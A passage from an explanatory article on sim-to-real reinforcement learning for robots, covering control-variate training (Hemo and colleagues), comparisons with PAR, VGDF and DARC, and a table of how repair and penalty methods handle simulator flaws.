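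In a second experiment, both approaches used a million steps in the "real" system, which was again simulated. The rival method collected data with a policy that sought task reward and fitted its simulator to predict well on average. New policies then trained entirely inside each finished simulator. Policies trained in the adversarial method's simulators came close to the best real return on all four tasks, while the rival method's policies failed on three. The approaches differed in both data collection and simulator fitting, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered more.

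At ten actions a second, a million steps take about 28 hours, far longer than the 256 seconds that Dao and Fern recorded. The error-seeking policy would also spend much of that time where the simulator is wrong, so in the building it would repeatedly drive into the barrier.

### Using the simulator only to reduce noise

A simulator can be useful even if nobody corrects it and no policy relies on its accuracy. In *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (November 2026), Hemo, Sefi and colleagues proposed learning from real outcomes and using simulated ones only to reduce chance variation.

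A control variate is a standard statistical method for this. Suppose an engineer wants to know how far a robot can push a typical box. She tries ten boxes and gets an average of 2.3 metres. The simulator predicts an average of 2.6 metres for the same ten boxes but only 2.4 for a million random ones, so her ten were probably easier to push than most. Subtracting the 0.2-metre difference from her measured average gives a better estimate of 2.1 metres. If the simulator overestimates every push by the same amount, that error appears in both of its averages and cancels.

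In general, she subtracts $\lambda$ times the difference. With the best $\lambda$ and unlimited simulation, the variance is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real results. At $\rho = 0.9$, ten real pushes give as precise an estimate as about 53 would without the simulator. At $\rho = 0$, the best $\lambda$ is zero, so the simulator does not affect the estimate.

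Hemo and colleagues apply this to the network that predicts future reward. Let $\delta_{\text{real}}$ be the network's error judged by the real next state, and $\delta_{\text{sim}}$ its error judged by where the simulator goes from the same state and action. The network trains to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\delta_{\text{real}}^2 - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{sim}}^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\left[w\,\delta_{\text{sim}}^2\right],$$

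where $w$ is how much more often a state-action pair occurs in the real data than in the simulated data. The two simulated terms cancel on average, however wrong the simulator is. The shortcut's predicted reward therefore comes from real attempts at it, and the missing barrier can't inflate it.

That cancellation requires the exact $w$. The practical method estimates $w$ with a classifier and never lets the total loss fall below zero, so some bias can return. The simulator can reduce the effect of chance in which states and actions the real data include, but not the randomness of the real next state. The method also has to reset the simulator to every real state it visits, which is impossible if the robot can't observe its full state.

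Hemo and colleagues compared it with two ways of handling simulated transitions, again using altered simulators as the "real" system. PAR lowers the reward of transitions that look unrealistic, and VGDF, the filter described earlier, discards transitions whose long-term values differ. All the policies trained first in simulation and then on both simulated and "real" data.

With small and medium mismatches, the methods did about equally well. With a large mismatch, the control variate clearly did best on the Ant. On the Walker, it tied with the filter, and both did better than the penalty. PAR's penalty weight was 1 on both robots, so a better-chosen weight might have narrowed the difference.

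The method adjusts $\lambda$ to the correlation it measures. On the Ant, $\lambda$ averaged 0.37 with the small mismatch and 0.08 with the large one. Its clearest win came with the large mismatch, when it almost ignored the simulator, which suggests that much of the advantage came from avoiding harm from bad simulated data. It also beat learning from real data alone in that test, but the published settings gave it five updates per real step, compared with one for the real-only method. Like DARC, it has to run partly trained policies in the real system.

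### Combining repair with a penalty

Suppose the simulated building has the wrong floor friction, lacks a barrier that exists in the real one, and has a wall where the real one has a door. The table compares how each approach would handle these flaws.

| Approach | Wrong friction | Missing barrier | Door treated as a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on divergence | Favours behaviour that friction affects little | Avoids the shortcut if the data include a collision | Never uses the door |
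| Randomisation | Copes if the range includes the real value | Copes if some versions have a barrier | Copes if some versions have a door |
| Parameter fitting | Corrects it from suitable data | Has no parameter to adjust | Has no parameter to adjust |
| Action transformation | Compensates for it | Copes if some simulated action stops the robot there | Cannot get the robot through |
| Adversarial simulator learning | Corrects it | Corrects it after real collisions | Corrects it after a real robot tries the door |
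| Control variate | Learns the real effect | Learns from real collisions | Learns if the real robot tries the door |

Repairing the simulator and adding a penalty suit different flaws. Wrong friction affects nearly everything the robot does, and in the earlier example a heavy enough penalty made the robot stand still. Fitting the friction would remove that problem and tighten the penalty's guarantee, and the engineer could then use a heavy penalty against the shortcut.

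Researchers have tested some combinations. Tiboni and colleagues fit a simulator and then randomise it, as do Dao and Fern. SCORE uses a scanned scene with randomised physical properties and restricts the policy to demonstrated behaviour, but its tests didn't measure each part's contribution separately. MOPO applies an uncertainty penalty inside a simulator learned from data. Singh penalised disagreement in his learned simulators of ANYmal D, and the resulting policies failed.

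An engineer could also add a divergence penalty when training in a repaired simulator, though Karnan and colleagues, Dao and Fern, and Dann and colleagues did not test this. A repair is only as good as the data it was fitted to, and a policy trained in the repaired simulator may move outside those data. A correction like DARC's might not help, because its classifiers would find little mismatch where the repair worked and would have no evidence outside the data. A penalty like FOOD's would at least keep the policy near recorded behaviour. The engineer should keep some real runs out of the fit and use them for the penalty, since a simulator will usually match the runs it was fitted to better than new ones. She could also reward unfamiliar behaviour while collecting data, as Shi and colleagues do, and penalise it only when training the final policy.

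Such a penalty might have kept Digit from attempting the backward walk that made it fall, but teaching it to walk backwards would still have required data it could not produce.
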